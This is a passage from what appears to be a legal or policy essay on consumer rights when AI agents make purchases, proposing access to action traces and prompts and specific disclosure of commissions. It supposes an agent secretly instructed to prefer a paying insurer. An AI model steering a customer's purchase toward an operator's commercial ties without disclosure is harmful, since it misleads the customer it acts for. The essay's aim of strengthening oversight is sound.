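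Operators could fairly object that few customers would read a trace, and that publishing a system prompt could help competitors or attackers. But customers could pass the trace to an ombudsman, a consumer group or another AI model. And as *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests, the operator could withhold the disputed part of the prompt from the customer but give it to an authority, which would decide whether it affected the complaint. Small operators would still have to pay for storage and staff, so the right should probably cover only actions with real consequences, such as payments, contracts and permanent deletions.

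The other possible duty is to disclose commercial ties. EU consumer law already bans search results that hide paid placement, but it isn't clear how the ban applies to an agent that buys without showing any results. A general notice that the operator "may receive commission" is too vague to help. A better rule would require a specific statement before the purchase, such as "We earn £40 if you buy this policy, and our software is instructed to prefer this insurer." Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that disclosure can backfire, so it should supplement a duty to follow the customer's instructions, not replace it.

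A narrow law on traces seems justified, and commission rules could build on existing consumer law. The operator should have to keep the trace for as long as the purchase can still cause a loss, plus enough time for the customer to complain.
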